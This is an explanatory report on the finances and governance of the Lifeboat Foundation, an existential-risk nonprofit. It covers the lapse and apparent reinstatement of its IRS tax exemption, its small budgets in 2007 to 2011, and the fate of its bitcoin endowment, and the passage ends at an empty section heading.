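# The Lifeboat Foundation: Funding, Finances and Governance

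## The foundation and its tax-exempt status

The Lifeboat Foundation is a small American nonprofit in Gardnerville, Nevada. Eric Klien, an online dating entrepreneur, founded it in 2002 and still runs it. It focuses on existential risks, meaning events that would kill everyone or do so much damage that civilisation never recovers. According to its *FAQ*, its mission is to encourage scientific progress while helping humanity survive such risks, including the misuse of genetic engineering, nanotechnology, robotics and AI.

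The foundation believes that slowing down a dangerous technology is usually not feasible, so it puts most of its hope in defences. It backs a $100 billion programme against biological viruses, a network of sensors that would act as an "immune system" against hostile nanomachines, and self-sustaining space colonies in case the other defences fail. Only governments or very large donors could pay for projects on that scale. The foundation asks the public for gifts and membership fees, and its tax status with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) affects how much those gifts cost donors.

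That standing is 501(c)(3) status, named after the section of the tax code on charitable, educational and scientific bodies. Organisations with this status are exempt from federal income tax, and their donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, within annual limits. The Lifeboat Foundation's page about ways to donate gives the example of someone who bought a property for $20,000 and donates it when it is worth $100,000. The donor avoids capital gains tax on the increase and can also deduct the full $100,000. At a 24% tax rate, the deduction alone could save the donor $24,000.

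Nonprofit status and tax-exempt status are different, though people often confuse them. A nonprofit corporation exists under state law and continues to exist if its federal exemption lapses. During a lapse, the foundation could still truthfully call itself a nonprofit, but not a 501(c)(3) organisation.

### What a nonprofit has to file

Most exempt organisations must file a return or notice with the IRS every year. Which one they file depends mainly on their gross receipts (everything received during the year, before costs) and total assets. The limits changed several times in a few years because the IRS introduced new forms for 2008 and gave small organisations time to adjust. *Form 990 Series*, an IRS notice from January 2009, set out the schedule, and the limits that began with 2010 still apply.

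| Tax year | Form 990-N | Form 990-EZ | Form 990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Receipts normally $25,000 or less | Receipts under $100,000 and assets under $250,000 | Receipts of $100,000 or more, or assets of $250,000 or more |
| 2008 | Receipts normally $25,000 or less | Receipts under $1 million and assets under $2.5 million | Receipts of $1 million or more, or assets of $2.5 million or more |
| 2009 | Receipts normally $25,000 or less | Receipts under $500,000 and assets under $1.25 million | Receipts of $500,000 or more, or assets of $1.25 million or more |
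| 2010 onward | Receipts normally $50,000 or less | Receipts under $200,000 and assets under $500,000 | Receipts of $200,000 or more, or assets of $500,000 or more |

These are minimum requirements, and an organisation may file a fuller form than it has to. Because the limits have changed, an organisation's filings can look erratic even when its finances are steady. A charity with receipts of $300,000 every year and few assets had to file the full Form 990 for 2007, could use the shorter Form 990-EZ for 2008 and 2009, and had to file the full form again for 2010.

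The public learns very different amounts from the three forms. Form 990 and Form 990-EZ both report income, spending, assets and officers' pay, but the full form gives much more detail. An organisation must show its return to anyone who asks (IRS, 2018), and the IRS also posts images of returns online. Form 990-N is an electronic postcard that gives a name, an address, an officer and a confirmation that receipts were under the limit, but no other financial details.

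The 990-N column of the table has no asset test, so an organisation could hold a large and growing amount of bitcoin, take in little during the year, and be required to file only the 990-N postcard publicly.

### How the exemption lapsed

An organisation that files none of these for three consecutive years loses its exemption automatically, without a decision by the IRS, according to the agency's *Automatic exemption revocation for nonfiling*. The revocation takes effect on the original due date of the third missing return. Returns are due on the 15th day of the fifth month after the organisation's tax year ends, which is 15 May for an organisation on the calendar year.

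After an automatic revocation, the IRS writes to the organisation at its last known address and adds its name to a public list, which is updated monthly. It also removes the organisation from Publication 78, the list of bodies that can receive deductible gifts. From the effective date of the revocation, the organisation may have to file ordinary income tax returns and pay any tax due. It cannot appeal, and the IRS's *Automatic revocation of exemption* states that the law forbids the agency to undo a proper revocation. The organisation can regain its exemption only by applying again and paying a fee.

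Protos, a cryptocurrency news site, reported in *Lifeboat Foundation can’t explain where its crypto donations go* that the foundation had been on the revocation list since 2020 and had last filed paperwork in 2016.

The "2016" in the Protos report is probably the tax year of the foundation's last return, not the year the foundation filed it. If the foundation keeps its books by the calendar year and lost its exemption in 2020, the third missing return was for 2019. The missing returns were then for 2017, 2018 and 2019, and the last return covered 2016 and was due in May 2017. If the foundation had instead filed its last return during 2016, that return would have covered 2015 at the latest, the missing returns would have been for 2016 to 2018, and the exemption would have ended in May 2019.

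Other explanations could also fit the dates. The IRS list gives both the date a revocation took effect and the date the IRS posted the name, and Protos does not specify which of them fell in 2020. A revocation in May 2019 would fit if the IRS took more than seven months to post the name. A tax year ending in the autumn would also fit, since the foundation could have filed a return for such a year before the end of 2016. Both explanations need an extra assumption, and 2017 to 2019 remains the most likely answer.

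Because of the pandemic, the IRS moved 2020 filing dates between 1 April and 14 July to 15 July, but its systems could not show the change on the list. According to the IRS's *The Tax Exempt Organization Search Tool*, an organisation with a listed revocation date of 15 May 2020 actually lost its exemption on 15 July.

The foundation might have kept its exemption with a single valid filing in the three years. The postcard would have been enough for any year in which the foundation's receipts were normally $50,000 or less.

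### The ruling of August 2024

The foundation appears to be tax-exempt again. Gudsy's *Lifeboat Foundation*, an entry in an online directory of nonprofits, describes it as a 501(c)(3) educational and scientific organisation and lists gifts to it as deductible. The entry gives August 2024 as the ruling date, the month in which the IRS recognised the exemption now on record. Gudsy names no source, but its wording, including the phrase "Unconditional Exemption", matches the categories in the IRS's downloadable master file of exempt organisations, so the directory probably copied the entry from there. That makes the date credible, though still second-hand. The IRS letter recognising the exemption, known as a determination letter, would confirm it directly.

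If the date is right, it almost certainly marks a reinstatement. The foundation dates from 2002, and it must have been tax-exempt before to appear on the revocation list. The IRS cannot reverse a proper revocation, so a later ruling for the same organization must come from a new application.

It is much less certain whether the new exemption is retroactive to 2020. The ruling letter is from August 2024 but may have an earlier effective date. The IRS's *Automatic revocation* guidance describes four routes to reinstatement, and the foundation's timing matters for all of them.

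Two of the routes require an organisation to apply within 15 months of its revocation letter or its appearance on the list, whichever is later. The easier one is for organisations that were small enough to file Form 990-EZ or 990-N in all three missing years and had never lost their exemption before. It restores the exemption from the date of revocation, and the organisation does not have to explain why it failed to file. The other route is for larger organisations and repeat cases. It is also retroactive, but the organisation has to file the missing returns and show reasonable cause for at least one of the three failures. For an organisation listed in 2020 and sent its letter at about the same time, the deadline passed by March 2022 at the latest. If it applied in time, an August 2024 ruling would mean that the IRS took about two and a half years to answer.

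After 15 months an organisation can still apply for a retroactive exemption, but on stricter terms. It must show reasonable cause for all three years, meaning that it used "ordinary business care and prudence" and still failed to file. It must also file paper returns for those years and every year since. An application in mid-2024 could require seven returns, for 2017 to 2023. The fourth route gives an exemption only from the postmark date of the application.

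The postmark route looks the most likely. It is the least work for a late applicant, and the IRS's *Reinstatement of tax-exempt status after automatic revocation* notes that in most cases the new exemption starts when the organisation applies. If so, the foundation had no exemption for about four years, from July 2020 until shortly before August 2024. This is an inference from the rules and the dates. The determination letter would settle the question, since a reinstated organisation's letter mentions the reinstatement and gives the effective date. Late returns for 2017 to 2019 would instead suggest a retroactive exemption.

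### Two articles and an old list

Protos has treated the exemption as still revoked in two articles. The first mentions the site's own coverage "all the way back in 2021" and has a correction dated 1 February, without a year. The second, *Lifeboat Foundation’s donations are a blast from crypto past*, was online by 2 February 2026. It links to the first and refers to a supposed donor's denial, which had prompted the correction, so the correction dates from February of a year between 2022 and 2026. The first article described the exemption's status correctly at the time if the correction was made in 2024 or earlier, but was already out of date if it was made later.

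The second article probably appeared about eighteen months after the ruling date. In it, Protos wrote that the foundation claims 501(c)(3) status despite having been on the revocation list since 2020, and that it "can't even maintain its non-profit status". Being on the list doesn't show that an organisation's status is still revoked. The IRS is legally required to publish the names of revoked organisations, and it leaves a name on the list after reinstatement unless the listing was a mistake. It warns users of its search tool about this and directs them to the Publication 78 data or the determination letter for an organisation's current status. The list also has a column for the date of any reinstatement.

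Protos asked the foundation to verify its status but had received no reply by publication. The foundation is partly to blame for the confusion, since a copy of the letter would have settled the question. But its silence is weak evidence that it lacks an exemption, and the directory entry is a better guide to its current status.

### What donors could deduct

Protos has a stronger case about the years before August 2024. Its first article quotes the foundation's donation page, which said gifts and membership fees were "tax-deductible to the fullest extent of the law". A lawyer might defend that wording as literally true, since the law allows no deduction for either when the recipient has no exemption, but an ordinary donor would read it as a promise of a deduction.

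A gift made before the foundation's name went onto the public list is generally still deductible, even if the exemption had already lapsed. When the IRS updated these rules in 2018, *The Tax Adviser*, a journal for accountants, explained that this protection does not cover a donor who knew of the revocation, expected it, or was responsible for the failure that led to it. An officer of the foundation who knew that the returns were missing could not have relied on this protection.

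The IRS explains that publishing a name on the list counts as notice to the public. Once the foundation's name appeared there, donors could no longer rely on its old determination letter or on an earlier official listing, even if they had looked only at the donation page.

If the new exemption runs from a postmark in 2024, a donor who gave $1,000 in 2022 and deducted it was not entitled to the deduction and, at a 24% tax rate, underpaid by $240. If the exemption is retroactive to 2020, the deduction was valid, because donors may rely on a new letter from the effective date stated in it. Gifts made since the 2024 postmark are deductible in either case.

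The amount of money this affected depends on how much the foundation received in those years and from whom. Donors who were outside the United States or never claimed a deduction lost nothing.

It is also unclear whether anyone at the foundation knew that the claim had become false. The IRS would have sent its letter to the last address it had on file. The foundation's longer guide to giving, which promises deductions for shares, property and life insurance, reads like old text. It twice calls the recipient "the Institute", as if someone had adapted it from another organisation's brochure. Neglect would explain the page as well as deceit would, and would also explain three years without a return, but the cost to a donor who relied on the page would have been the same either way.

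## Income and spending in the tax returns

The foundation's tax returns show a very small organisation, which ran on roughly $36,000 to $50,000 a year from 2007 to 2011. These figures come from a commenter on an online forum who read five returns on GuideStar, a database of American nonprofits, and posted notes that rounded the amounts and included only some of the lines. The file names on GuideStar contain the foundation's tax number, 80-0034805, so the returns belong to the right organisation. All five appear to be Form 990-EZ, the shorter return.

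In the table, "not noted" means the commenter's notes give no amount, and "missing" means no return for that year has been found.

| Tax year | Revenue | Main expenses | Officers' pay | Year-end assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| 2007 | Budget of about $50,000 | Publishing, amount not noted | Not noted | Not noted |
| 2008 | Budget of about $50,000 | Publishing, amount not noted | Not noted | Not noted |
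| 2009 | Budget of about $50,000 | Publishing, amount not noted | Not noted | Not noted |
| 2010 | $36,000 in donations | Contractors $25,000; rent $6,500; miscellaneous $4,000; printing about $100 | None | Savings of about $10,000; total not noted |
| 2011 | $50,200 | Contractors $32,500; the rest not noted | $29,800 to Klien | Not noted |
| 2012–2016 | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| 2017–2019 | Missing, probably never filed | Missing | Missing | Missing |
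| 2020 onward | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |

The gaps probably have different causes. Before 2007, a charity whose annual receipts were normally $25,000 or less did not have to file, so the foundation may have had no returns to file in its first years. At least some returns or postcards should exist for 2012 to 2016, because the foundation kept its tax exemption until about 2020. Any ordinary income tax returns it filed during the lapse that followed are confidential, so the public may never see figures for those years.

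The foundation would have had to resume filing an annual return or postcard with its new exemption in 2024. Gudsy's directory entry gives the same tax number but no figures for income or assets. That would fit an organisation that files only the postcard, though the directory may not list such figures.

### Where the money went in 2010

The commenter's notes are most complete for 2010. The four known expenses add up to about $35,600, almost exactly what the foundation received in donations. Contractors accounted for 70% of the spending and rent for another 18%. The foundation ended the year with a slight surplus, and its savings account grew to about $10,000.

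Charities also use Form 990-EZ to describe their main accomplishments and give the cost of each. The foundation listed $4,000 for designing its website and $600 for "educational videos". An attached list of purchases included software licences, a Mac and DVD items. Some of this money may also be included in the $4,000 of miscellaneous costs, so the two sets of figures shouldn't be added together.

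This budget fits the foundation's own account of how it works. Its *Procedures* page describes the website as its main method, chosen because it is cheap, alongside small research grants. The page also describes the foundation's programmes as outlines "that others would implement". Protos complained that the foundation claims to be working on an asteroid shield, a nanotechnology shield and space habitats but has shown no proof of development. The returns suggest that the foundation did not have the money to develop any of them. In 2010, it spent about $4,600 on the website and videos that described such ideas to the public.

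### Klien's pay

The 2010 return lists Klien as president, working 60 hours a week, and shows no pay for him or anyone else. It also shows $25,000 in fees to independent contractors, with no breakdown. The commenter wondered who these contractors were and later found an apparent answer in the 2011 return, which lists $29,800 in compensation for Klien and $32,500 on line 13, the Form 990-EZ line for professional fees and payments to contractors. The commenter concluded that Klien was the contractor.

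For 2011 this is very likely right, although the two amounts are on different parts of the form and nothing in the commenter's notes directly connects them. If Klien's pay had been separate from the contractor fees, the foundation would have spent $62,300 on the two together, $12,100 more than its revenue for the year. It started the year with about $10,000 in savings and probably still had rent to pay. Unless it had other assets or borrowed money, at least part of Klien's pay must have been included in the $32,500 of contractor fees. If all of it was, Klien received 92% of those fees and $2,700 went to others.

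Klien's pay was 59% of the foundation's revenue in 2011, though the salary was not large. If Klien worked 60 hours a week, as in 2010, it came to about $9.55 an hour, slightly above Nevada's minimum wage at the time. A donor who expected the money to go to research might still object that most of it paid for one person's time. The returns give little information about what Klien did with those hours, so it is hard to judge from them whether the pay was good value.

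The evidence that the contractor fees included pay for Klien is weaker for 2010. The fees were similar in size to those in 2011, and Klien was also working full-time as president that year with no declared income from the foundation. If Klien received the same 92% share as in 2011, the pay would have been about $23,000. But Klien could have worked unpaid in 2010 and started taking pay in 2011. Some of the fees may have gone to web designers, since the foundation was paying for a website in 2010.

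If the commenter is right about 2010, the return was wrong to show no compensation, because filers must report officers' pay whether the officers are employees or contractors. The error would matter because officers' pay is one of the few things an outsider can check on the short form. It would not by itself show that the foundation meant to hide anything. Whoever filled in the form may have taken "compensation" to mean wages, and the foundation disclosed Klien's pay the following year. The foundation's books for 2010 would show whether the commenter is right.

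The commenter, who disliked the foundation for other reasons, saw nothing obviously wrong with the expenses in the 2007 to 2009 returns. This is at most mildly reassuring, because the commenter said they had read only the occasional filing, and a return alone doesn't show whether an expense was padded.

### The $500,000 total

In December 2011, Ashlee Vance reported in *Bloomberg Businessweek* that the foundation had raised over $500,000 in total. The money came from individuals and from companies that matched their employees' donations. Vance wrote that most of it went to "supporting conferences and publishing papers".

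The total is possible. If the foundation raised $50,000 a year from 2007 to 2009, then adding $36,000 for 2010 and $50,200 for 2011 gives $236,200. It would have needed to raise about $264,000 more from 2002 to 2006, or about $53,000 a year. That is slightly more than it raised in a typical later year, which would be surprising for a new organisation, though a few large early gifts could explain it.

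Returns from those years would be a good test. At $53,000 a year, the foundation would have been well above the $25,000 limit and would have had to file. If it was below the limit throughout, it could hardly have raised more than $125,000 in the five years, and the total would be closer to $360,000. The numbers might also differ because a lifetime total can include donated work or unpaid pledges, which a small charity's return would normally leave out.

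The description of the spending is harder to reconcile with the returns. In 2010 the foundation spent about $100 on printing. Even if all the miscellaneous costs were also for conferences and papers, the total would be $4,100, or 12% of the year's spending. In 2011 payments to contractors, probably mostly Klien's pay, took 65% of revenue and left at most $17,700 of it for everything else, including rent. Unless the contractors worked on conferences and papers, those activities could have received at most about $22,000 of the $86,200 that came in over the two years.

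The claim that "most" of the $500,000 went to conferences and papers could still be correct if the earlier years were very different. At least $228,000, or 55%, of the roughly $414,000 raised before 2010 would have to have been spent on them. The commenter did notice heavy spending on publishing in the 2007 to 2009 returns, so this isn't absurd. However, the relevant line on the form combines printing and publications with postage and shipping, so it would also include any mailings to potential donors.

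The foundation's own description gives Vance's account little support. Its undated *Procedures* page mentions conferences as something it will arrange "as we grow", though it could have supported other people's conferences before then. In a 2010 article by Vance for *The New York Times*, Sonia Arrison, a writer on one of the foundation's advisory boards, called it "basically a Website, that raises money for various things". That description matches the returns better, at least for 2010 and 2011.

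### Money for outside projects

The only payment to an outside project with a known amount is a $1,000 science fiction prize. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Lifeboat to the Stars* (2012) announced an award of that name, to be presented the following year at the Campbell Conference in Kansas, where the theme was interstellar travel. Rob Sawyer, a science fiction writer who coordinated the judges, reported in *Lifeboat to the Stars winners* (2013) that Kevin J. Anderson and Steven Savile split the $1,000 for their book *Tau Ceti* and each received a trophy. The judges came from the foundation's advisory boards. The trophies and any travel would have added to the cost, but Sawyer gives no figures for them.

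The foundation later made a grant to Teachers in Space, a nonprofit that helps schools fly experiments on gliders, balloons and rockets. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Press Releases* (2018) page announced in January 2018 that the group had won the foundation's "Dream Project" contest, and promised to fund classroom experiments aboard Perlan II, a glider built to reach the stratosphere. In a second release that April, the Lifeboat Foundation (2018) said it had made the award in December 2017. The money would let Teachers in Space send two instructors to the airport at Minden, Nevada, for six days in May to test equipment on the glider's flights and visit local schools.

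Three experiments were due to fly. A school in Connecticut would measure radiation with two Geiger counters, a school in New York would study how radiation affects plant seeds, and a science museum in Oregon would send up marshmallows to see how they behaved at low pressure. NASA had paid separately to adapt the experiment platform to a suborbital spaceship, so the foundation's grant did not cover the whole project.

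Neither release gives the size of the grant. Based on six days of travel for two people, a guess is a few thousand dollars, though the grant may also have covered flights. Form 990-EZ has a line for grants, but the 2017 return is probably one of those the foundation never filed.

Plans on the foundation's website are weaker evidence. The Lifeboat Foundation's *EM Launch Competitition* [sic] describes a contest in which teams would build devices to launch small gliders. Its budget allots $1,000 to each of eight groups, and the $8,000 total would have been 22% of all donations in 2010. But this is a proposal, and there is no sign that the contest took place or that anyone received the money.

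When the foundation supports someone else's crowdfunding campaign, the total raised includes gifts from every backer. If the foundation publicises a campaign and gives it $500, and the campaign raises $50,000, only the $500 would appear among the foundation's expenses. If it only publicises the campaign, it might have no expense to report.

### What the returns leave out

The commenter was frustrated that the 2010 return did not show where the donations came from. This is normal, since a charity may have to give the IRS the names of its larger donors but can leave them out of the public copy. The omission is not evidence either way about the foundation's honesty, and Protos found that the foundation voluntarily names some donors on its website.

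The lack of detail about spending is more of a problem, because an outsider can see how much the foundation spent under each heading but often can't connect the money to a paper, an event or a person. The 2007 to 2009 returns showed substantial publishing costs, but the commenter could not find out from them what the foundation had published. Its best-known book, the anthology *Visions of the Future*, came out in 2015, so it can't explain those costs. The 2010 return gives a total for contractors without naming any.

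None of the known figures includes bitcoin, because the foundation started its bitcoin fund in 2013, two years after the last return the commenter read.

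## Donors and the Bitcoin Endowment Fund

The Lifeboat Foundation depended on small gifts and membership fees before it turned to bitcoin. Its *Join Us* page offers several classes of membership. Every member can ask for a free book, such as Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, and members from Executive Class upwards can join a private mailing list with the foundation's advisers. The foundation prefers members to one-off donors because it thinks a larger membership gives it more influence with lawmakers and the press.

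The Lifeboat Foundation's most ambitious fundraising scheme, *Lifeboat 500*, asks 500 people or organisations to give $1,000 a year for 25 years. In return they can claim free entry to planetariums for themselves and three guests and, after a year, a marble trophy with a working hourglass. With all 500 places filled, the scheme would bring in $500,000 a year, about ten times the foundation's revenue in 2011. It can't have come close, since the $36,000 donated to the foundation in 2010 would have covered at most 36 members.

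The foundation encourages members to have their employers match their fees. In its guide to giving, it also invites people to leave it money in their wills. Unrestricted bequests of more than $1,000 are supposed to go into a "Lifeboat Endowment Fund", which is separate from the bitcoin fund and meant to cover running costs permanently. The fund's balance, if any, is unknown.

The foundation has also tried crowdfunding. In August 2014 the bitcoin exchange Safello chose it as one of three charities for the launch of its free donation pages, according to CoinDesk's *Safello Launches Free Bitcoin Fundraising Service for Charities*. In late 2025 the foundation appealed for $25,000 in what it called its "first fundraiser in six years". It added that Facebook had begun paying it for activity on its page, which had more than 11,000 followers. If the six-year figure is correct, the foundation ran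 no fundraising campaign while its tax exemption had lapsed, which would have limited the number of donors who wrongly expected a deduction.

The donors have changed too. In its later article, Protos found that most of them now look like businesses paying for a name, logo and link on the foundation's website, presumably to rank higher in search engines. They include divorce lawyers, personal injury lawyers, casinos and cannabis dispensaries. Protos inferred the motive from the kinds of firm on the list, which is reasonable because these firms compete hard for search traffic and have no obvious interest in existential risk. The lapse in the exemption would have mattered little to them, because a business can usually deduct advertising costs anyway. Protos gives no amounts, so these businesses may not provide most of the money even if they are most of the donors.

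### The start of the bitcoin fund

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no government or central bank behind it. People hold bitcoins at addresses, which work a little like numbered accounts, and a public ledger called the blockchain records every payment between addresses.

The foundation announced its Bitcoin Endowment Fund on 20 March 2013, during a banking crisis in Cyprus. The European Union and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had agreed to a rescue that would take money from bank depositors, and the Cypriot parliament had rejected it the day before the announcement. The foundation called this "attempted EU-IMF grab of bank accounts" the key event behind its decision (Lifeboat Foundation, 2013). A revised rescue went ahead later that month and cost many large depositors about half their money.

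Cyprus was probably not the only reason for the change. The foundation also credited encouragement from its larger donors and said that a pledge from Brian Cartmell, an internet entrepreneur known for the email filter Spam Arrest, had made the change possible. Cartmell pledged 500 bitcoins and offered to match the next 500 that others gave. At about $64 each, his 500 bitcoins were worth $32,000, or 80% of the "almost $40,000" the foundation said the fund was worth on the day of the announcement.

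The Lifeboat Foundation planned to keep its bitcoins and let them gain value, whereas charities often sell donated cryptocurrency at once. The cryonics organisation Alcor, for example, converted a gift of a million NXT coins into about $44,000, according to Fight Aging!'s *Cryptocurrency Donations to Alcor and the Brain Preservation Foundation*. On its *Bitcoin Endowment Fund* page, the foundation urges other nonprofits to keep their bitcoins too instead of "just spending them all". It also promises to spend ordinary money donated through the page on bitcoins or related hardware, so some of the coins at its addresses may have been bought rather than donated.

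The foundation called its bitcoin endowment fund the world's first. Nonprofit Quarterly wrote in September 2014 that the fund "appears to be" the first at a nonprofit.

### How much of the growth came from gifts

The fund's dollar value rose quickly. By April, gifts and pledges had reached a reported $72,000. Gioia (2013) gave a figure of $114,310 in *Alternative fundraising*, posted on 16 April, and wrote that the fund had already passed its $80,000 goal. Bitcoin's price was changing so fast that both figures could be right for the same number of coins a few days apart. The price peaked at about $266 on 10 April and had fallen below $100 by the time the article appeared.

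The Lifeboat Foundation gave a new total in September in *World’s first bitcoin endowment fund nears one hundred thousand dollars* (2013), and another two months later in *World’s first bitcoin endowment fund passes half a million dollars* (2013). Dividing each stated value by the price of a bitcoin gives a rough number of coins. The last row of the table uses the foundation's own count, as quoted in *LifeBoat Foundation Now accepting Peercoin Donations*, an undated forum post apparently from late 2013.

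| Date in 2013 | Stated value | Price of one bitcoin | Number of bitcoins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March | Almost $40,000 | About $64 | Up to 625 |
| 21 September | Nearly $100,000 | About $125 | Up to 800 |
| 22 November | $500,000 | About $770 | About 650 |
| Late in the year | $545,600 | $741.01 | 736 |

The first three rows use approximate market prices, which could differ by 10% or more between exchanges. That difference is enough to explain why the number of coins seems to fall between September and November.

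Between 21 September and 22 November, the price of bitcoin rose about sixfold, while the stated value of the fund rose only fivefold. Without any new donations, a fund worth $100,000 on the first date would have grown to $616,000 by the second, so the price alone can account for the whole increase.

The rounding could still hide some new gifts. If the fund was worth only $95,000 in September and the foundation used a high price of $140 per bitcoin, it would have had 679 bitcoins and needed 57 more to reach 736. At $741 each, those 57 would be worth about $42,000, so the rise in bitcoin's price would still account for more than 90% of the fund's growth from $95,000 to $545,600.

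In both releases, the foundation wrote that the fund had "soared" thanks to Cartmell's pledge, but it had already announced that pledge in March. The same 500 bitcoins had since risen in value from $32,000 to about $385,000.

There is also some doubt about how many of the 736 bitcoins the foundation had received. It said the count was "including pledges", but it also said all the coins were stored in ten wallets, which could not be true of any pledged coins it had yet to receive. Without Cartmell's 500, the foundation would have had 236 bitcoins, worth about $175,000.

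Cartmell probably paid the 500 bitcoins. Protos describes them as a donation and reports that the foundation received more than 1,100, a total that would be hard to reach without them. It is less clear whether Cartmell also paid the match. The offer was still open on 22 November, and the forum post mentions "a double 500BTC pledge" due at the end of the day it was written. A large matching gift would help explain the increase from 736 bitcoins to more than 1,100, but so would several years of smaller gifts.

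At the March 2013 price, 1,100 bitcoins were worth about $70,000. They were worth $137,500 at September's price and about $815,000 at the price of $741.01 given in the forum post. The price passed $1,000 before the end of the year and later fell by 85% (Fortune, 2025).

If the foundation had kept all 1,100 bitcoins, they would have been worth about $70 million in 2026, a thousand times their value in March 2013. This estimate uses a price of about $64,000 per bitcoin, calculated from Harvard's holding in a bitcoin fund. Bitcoin Magazine's *Endowment* page put Harvard's 3,044,612 shares at about $110.6 million in 2026, after a slide in the price, and each share represents roughly 0.00057 of a bitcoin. The foundation clearly has not kept all of its coins at the addresses it used to list.

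### Donors, advisers and disputed names

Readers of the foundation's publicity could easily mistake its advisers for donors. Its September 2013 release names 23 "bitcoin-related board members", including Vitalik Buterin, who later co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum. They had agreed to advise the foundation, or at least to appear on its lists. The release identifies only Cartmell as having promised money.

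| Person | Evidence of a gift | Amount | Listed as an adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Cartmell | Foundation's releases; Protos | 500 bitcoins | Yes |
| "Josh from BFL" | Forum post | 25 bitcoins | Probably, as Josh Zerlan |
| Charlie Lee, founder of Litecoin | Protos, from the donor list | 10 litecoins | Not in the 2013 releases |
| Vitalik Buterin | Protos | Not given | Yes |
| Charlie Shrem, bitcoin entrepreneur | Protos, from the donor list | Not given | Yes |
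| Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of Skype | Protos, from the donor list | Not given | Not in the 2013 releases |
| J.R. Willett, designer of Mastercoin | Protos, from the donor list; Willett denies it | Under $5 | Yes |

BFL was Butterfly Labs, which made computers for mining bitcoin. The foundation added Zerlan, a Butterfly Labs executive, to its list of bitcoin advisers between September and November.

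Recruiting advisers seems to have brought in some gifts. One donor wrote in a forum post that they first heard of the foundation when it invited them to join its bitcoin panel. They then gave 0.2 bitcoins, worth about $150, and persuaded the foundation to accept peercoin as well.

Willett's case shows that the donor list is not fully reliable. The first Protos article originally named Willett as a donor, and a copy that another site posted in January 2024 still does. Willett then told Protos that they were a member but had never donated, and Protos removed the name. The correction must therefore date from 1 February 2024, so the article was right about the foundation's tax status at the time.

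When Protos returned to the subject, the foundation still listed Willett for less than $5. Someone else could have sent a few cents in Willett's name, since anyone can pay into a public address. The foundation could also have made a mistake, or Willett could have forgotten a tiny gift. The entry is a reason to look for a second source before describing anyone on the list as a donor.

Protos' *Lifeboat Bitcoin fund, El Salvador loan, Chia warranty ploy* also calls the foundation "Jeffrey Epstein-linked", referring to the late financier and sex offender. This should be treated as Protos' own description until a first-hand document supports it.

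### What became of the coins

The two Protos articles seem to contradict each other. In the first, from early 2024, Protos reported that the wallets then listed on the foundation's website had "nearly nothing in them" and that no one knew what had happened to the money. In the second, online by February 2026, it wrote that the foundation "continues to hold significant holdings".

Both could be true, because the first Protos article covers the addresses listed at the time, while the second covers addresses the foundation had listed previously. The foundation seems to have changed its addresses. Its November 2013 release gives a donation address beginning with "1Lifeboat". The online copy of its September release gives one beginning with "1Endowment", but the sentence around it still describes an address beginning with "1Lifeboat". Someone probably replaced the address later and forgot to change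 the description. Anyone tracing the coins would need old copies of the website as well as the current one.

An address can also become empty when its owner spends only a little of the money in it, because bitcoin software has to spend each payment received in full and return any excess as change. Suppose Cartmell sent 500 bitcoins in a single payment and the foundation later spent 5 of them. Its software would send 5 to the recipient and the other 495 back to the foundation, usually at a new address. The listed address would then show a balance of zero, although the foundation still had 99% of the gift.

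The blockchain reliably shows how much arrived at an address, when it left and where it went next, but not who controls the next address. The same problem arose in 2022 with Luna Foundation Guard, a body that held reserves for a failed cryptocurrency. Its address received and then sent out all 70,736 of its bitcoins, and The Block's *Over $1.2 billion in bitcoin reserves remains unaccounted for by Luna Foundation Guard* (2022) does not establish where many of them went.

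Protos found transfers between the Lifeboat Foundation's addresses and addresses labelled as belonging to the exchanges Coinbase, Binance, Bitfinex and Cryptsy. Such labels usually come from companies that analyse the blockchain, and they can be wrong. If they are right, the foundation may have sold coins, swapped them for other currencies or left them in an account. An exchange pools its customers' coins and records their trades in its own books, so the blockchain does not show what the foundation did with its coins there.

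The foundation's dealings with exchanges must have spanned at least a year and a half, because Cryptsy collapsed in January 2016 and Binance did not open until July 2017. The transfers involving Binance fall in the period for which the foundation probably filed no tax returns.

The total of 1,100 bitcoins may also be too high. Protos observed that coins often moved on to other addresses belonging to the foundation, and if its count includes any of these transfers, it counts the same coins twice. Protos also reports that the foundation received about 190 ether, the currency of Ethereum, from an address labelled as Bitfinex. It treats the ether as donations, but the foundation could have bought it with bitcoins it had sent to the exchange.

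The foundation's appeal in late 2025 makes it unlikely that it still had anything like 1,100 bitcoins that it was free to spend. The foundation asked for $25,000, less than the price of half a bitcoin, and the appeal's long summary of current activities leaves out the bitcoin fund. An organisation with tens of millions of dollars would have little reason to ask for so little, although charities with large endowments do still ask for money, and Protos gives no figure for the "significant holdings".

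There is no sign that the foundation has ever publicly explained where the coins went, and neither Protos article includes an explanation from it. In September 2013 the foundation wanted to fund cryptography projects once other donors had matched Cartmell's 500 coins, but by November it was asking the public how to spend the fund.

The Lifeboat Foundation could give a better account of its bitcoins without much difficulty. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, once received a gift of almost the same size, 726 bitcoins worth $95,070.73. It published a link to the transaction and explained what it would do with the money. The Lifeboat Foundation could prove that it controls an address by signing a message with the address's private key, and it could publish its exchange statements to show what it has sold.

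### The missing returns for 2013 to 2016

No tax return has been found for 2013 to 2016, so it is impossible to check whether the foundation reported the coins. An estimate of their value could still indicate whether they brought the foundation's assets to the $500,000 that required the full Form 990.

| End of year | Approximate price | Bitcoins needed to reach $500,000 | Value of 736 | Value of 1,100 |
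|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $754 | 664 | $555,000 | $829,000 |
| 2014 | $320 | 1,563 | $236,000 | $352,000 |
| 2015 | $431 | 1,161 | $317,000 | $474,000 |
| 2016 | $964 | 519 | $710,000 | $1,060,000 |

If the Lifeboat Foundation actually received the 736 bitcoins and kept them, their market value would have required it to file the full Form 990 for 2013 and 2016. It could have filed the shorter Form 990-EZ for 2014 and 2015, unless its receipts or other assets were too large.

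The accounting method could change that answer. Many American organisations at the time recorded bitcoin at its value on the day they received it and did not raise the figure when the price went up. On that basis, the coins that arrived in March 2013 would have stayed on the books at about $64 each, and the fund's recorded value might never have reached $500,000. Sales would have counted separately as receipts, so selling 200 bitcoins at $1,000 each would have reached the $200,000 limit, whatever their value on arrival.

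The missing 2017 return might have been the most informative. Bitcoin ended that year at about $14,000, so the foundation would have had to file a full Form 990 if it held 36 coins, valued at market price.

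## Who makes the decisions

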